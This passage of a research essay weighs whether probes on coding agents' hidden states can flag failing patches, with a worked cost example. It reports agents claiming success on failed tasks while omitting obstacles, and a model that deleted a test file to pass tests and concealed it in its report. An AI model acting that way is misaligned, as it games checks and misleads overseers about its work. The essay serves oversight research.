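Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would rule out task difficulty as the explanation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this for the first ten turns of coding runs and found almost no signal in the hidden states, but they didn't test the end of the run. For single programs, Miglani and colleagues found a signal among programs written for the same task, but the model's output probabilities were about as informative as its hidden states.

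Visible test output matters just as much. If an agent sees a test fail and dismisses it, its hidden states will probably still reflect the failure, and a defender of the argument could reasonably call that doubt. But a probe wouldn't be the only way to find the problem, because someone reading the trajectory could see the same failed test.

The experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues partly addresses this. On the phone inputs, a classifier that used only the text had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the probes. In the other two settings, the text classifier and the probes all scored perfectly, so the probes' results there show only that the models had processed an obvious cue. Even on phones, the probes used information that a careful reader could also find in the screen description. The experiment wasn't designed to detect doubt without visible evidence.

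Silva and colleagues have published their trajectories, which would allow a proper test on code. Other researchers could rerun the trajectories through the same models and save the hidden state at the end of the final message. They would keep only runs in which the last visible test passed, and compare failed and successful runs of the same task. The probe would also have to outperform a text monitor and simple measures such as the number of steps. The second premise has the least support so far.

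### Could the model use the information in its report?

A probe's success doesn't show that the model can use the information the probe detects. The steering experiments on code don't settle this either, since most did little to make programs more correct and none tested the model's reports about its code.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used activation patching to trace how the information affects a decision, copying hidden states from one run into another and measuring how the output changed. By about the middle layers, information about the observation had reached the position where the model makes its decision. In the last layers, information from the record had more influence. This suggests that the model has the evidence of failure available but gives too much weight to the claim of success.

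They also built a veto that blocks a decision when the probe indicates that the last step failed. In tests with artificially added failures, it raised task success by 18.7 percentage points in the household game, 5.0 in the shop and 5.1 in a phone simulator. In the shop and the phone simulator, it did better than the same number of random vetoes. They don't claim this for the household game in the paper's summary, so some of the gain there, which was the largest, may come simply from making the agent try again.

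The veto shows that the signal can improve an agent's behaviour, but an outside classifier uses it, not the model. Fine-tuning is better evidence for the third premise. It removed the models' bias towards the record, though only in the settings used for training. The models may have learned either to use information already in their hidden states or to process the screen in a new way.

Researchers could test this on a coding agent by steering along the probe's direction while the agent writes its report, and checking whether this changes how likely the report is to mention a problem.

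### Does the report leave it out?

Agents do leave problems out of their reports. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested a desktop-software agent on 361 tasks. It failed 71 of them, and in 64 of those runs it claimed success at the end. In 61 of the 64, the agent acknowledged no obstacle in its report.

The agent's reasoning often contained doubts that its report left out. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," and later declared the task done. Phrases about being stuck or needing a new approach appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, though part of this gap is because failed runs were 2.4 times as long. Someone with access to the reasoning could find this kind of doubt without a probe.

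Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which some of the relevant information appeared only in the hidden states. During training, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five target tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

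Anthropic examined the hidden states with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe them in words. Around the deletion, the descriptions included worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", although the model's text contained no mention of grading. A sparse-autoencoder feature that Anthropic associates with knowingly breaking rules was also active.

This looks more like concealment than doubt about the code. The model had already seen the test fail, and the command that deleted the file is in the transcript. Only the apparent concern about grading was missing from the text. Anthropic warns that activation verbalizers can make up details, and did not test whether the concern affected what the model did. The case comes from an early version of the model, and Anthropic describes such hidden reasoning about graders as rare.

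The fourth premise is therefore well supported for problems visible in the run, but for warnings that exist only in the hidden states, it depends on first showing that coding agents have them.

### Checking 1,000 finished patches

A probe could be useful even if it didn't detect doubt. Suppose agents declare 1,000 patches finished and 300 of them fail. A probe that flags 70% of the failing patches and 20% of the good ones would produce these results:

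| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing patches | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Good patches | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The probe flags 350 patches, of which 210 (60%) fail. Of the patches it doesn't flag, 14% also fail. If the scores for good and failing patches follow normal distributions with equal spread, these results correspond to an AUC of about 0.83. That is the best AUC Silva and colleagues report for predicting whether code passes all tests, so this is an optimistic example of what a probe could do at the end of a run.

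The alternative is to run more tests. Suppose a new set of tests catches 80% of failing patches and never rejects a good one. Testing all 1,000 patches would find 240 failures. Testing the 350 patches flagged by the probe would find 168, twice the 84 found by testing 350 random patches, for the same amount of testing.

Testing the other 650 patches would find 72 more failures, or one for every nine tests. If a test run costs one dollar, each extra failure costs about nine dollars to find, which is probably worth paying if the software matters. If the check is a half-hour review by a programmer, each extra failure takes about four and a half hours to find, and it makes more sense to use a probe to decide which patches to review first.

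This assumes that someone has written tests that catch the remaining faults, and writing them may take the most work. The final tests in FEATUREARC show that letting the agent write more of its own tests may not help much. The new tests should come from a source less likely to share the agent's misunderstanding, such as a person or a different model working from the specification.

The first round of checks in the study by Luo and colleagues caught 61% of wrong solutions and raised false alarms on at most 10% of correct ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe in the example would catch only about 53% of wrong solutions. But agents have usually run such checks before they declare a patch finished. A probe's value then depends on how many of the remaining faults it can detect, which its overall AUC doesn't measure.

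A score that reflected only task difficulty could still help to decide which patches to check, but simpler measures might then do just as well. In the desktop study by Kumar and colleagues, a monitor that used no hidden states predicted failure with an AUC of 0.828. The total number of tokens the agent had written reached 0.802 on its own, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Most alarms would be false if failures were rare, as with REVA's security warnings. If only 50 of the 1,000 patches failed, the same probe would raise 225 alarms, of which 35 (16%) would be correct.

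An undetected failing patch can hinder the next agent that works on the code. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents code that an earlier agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. On the benchmark's repository tasks, the typical submission passed 98.4% of those tests. Even so, the new agents' solve rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from the original code. In 59% to 88% of their failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start.
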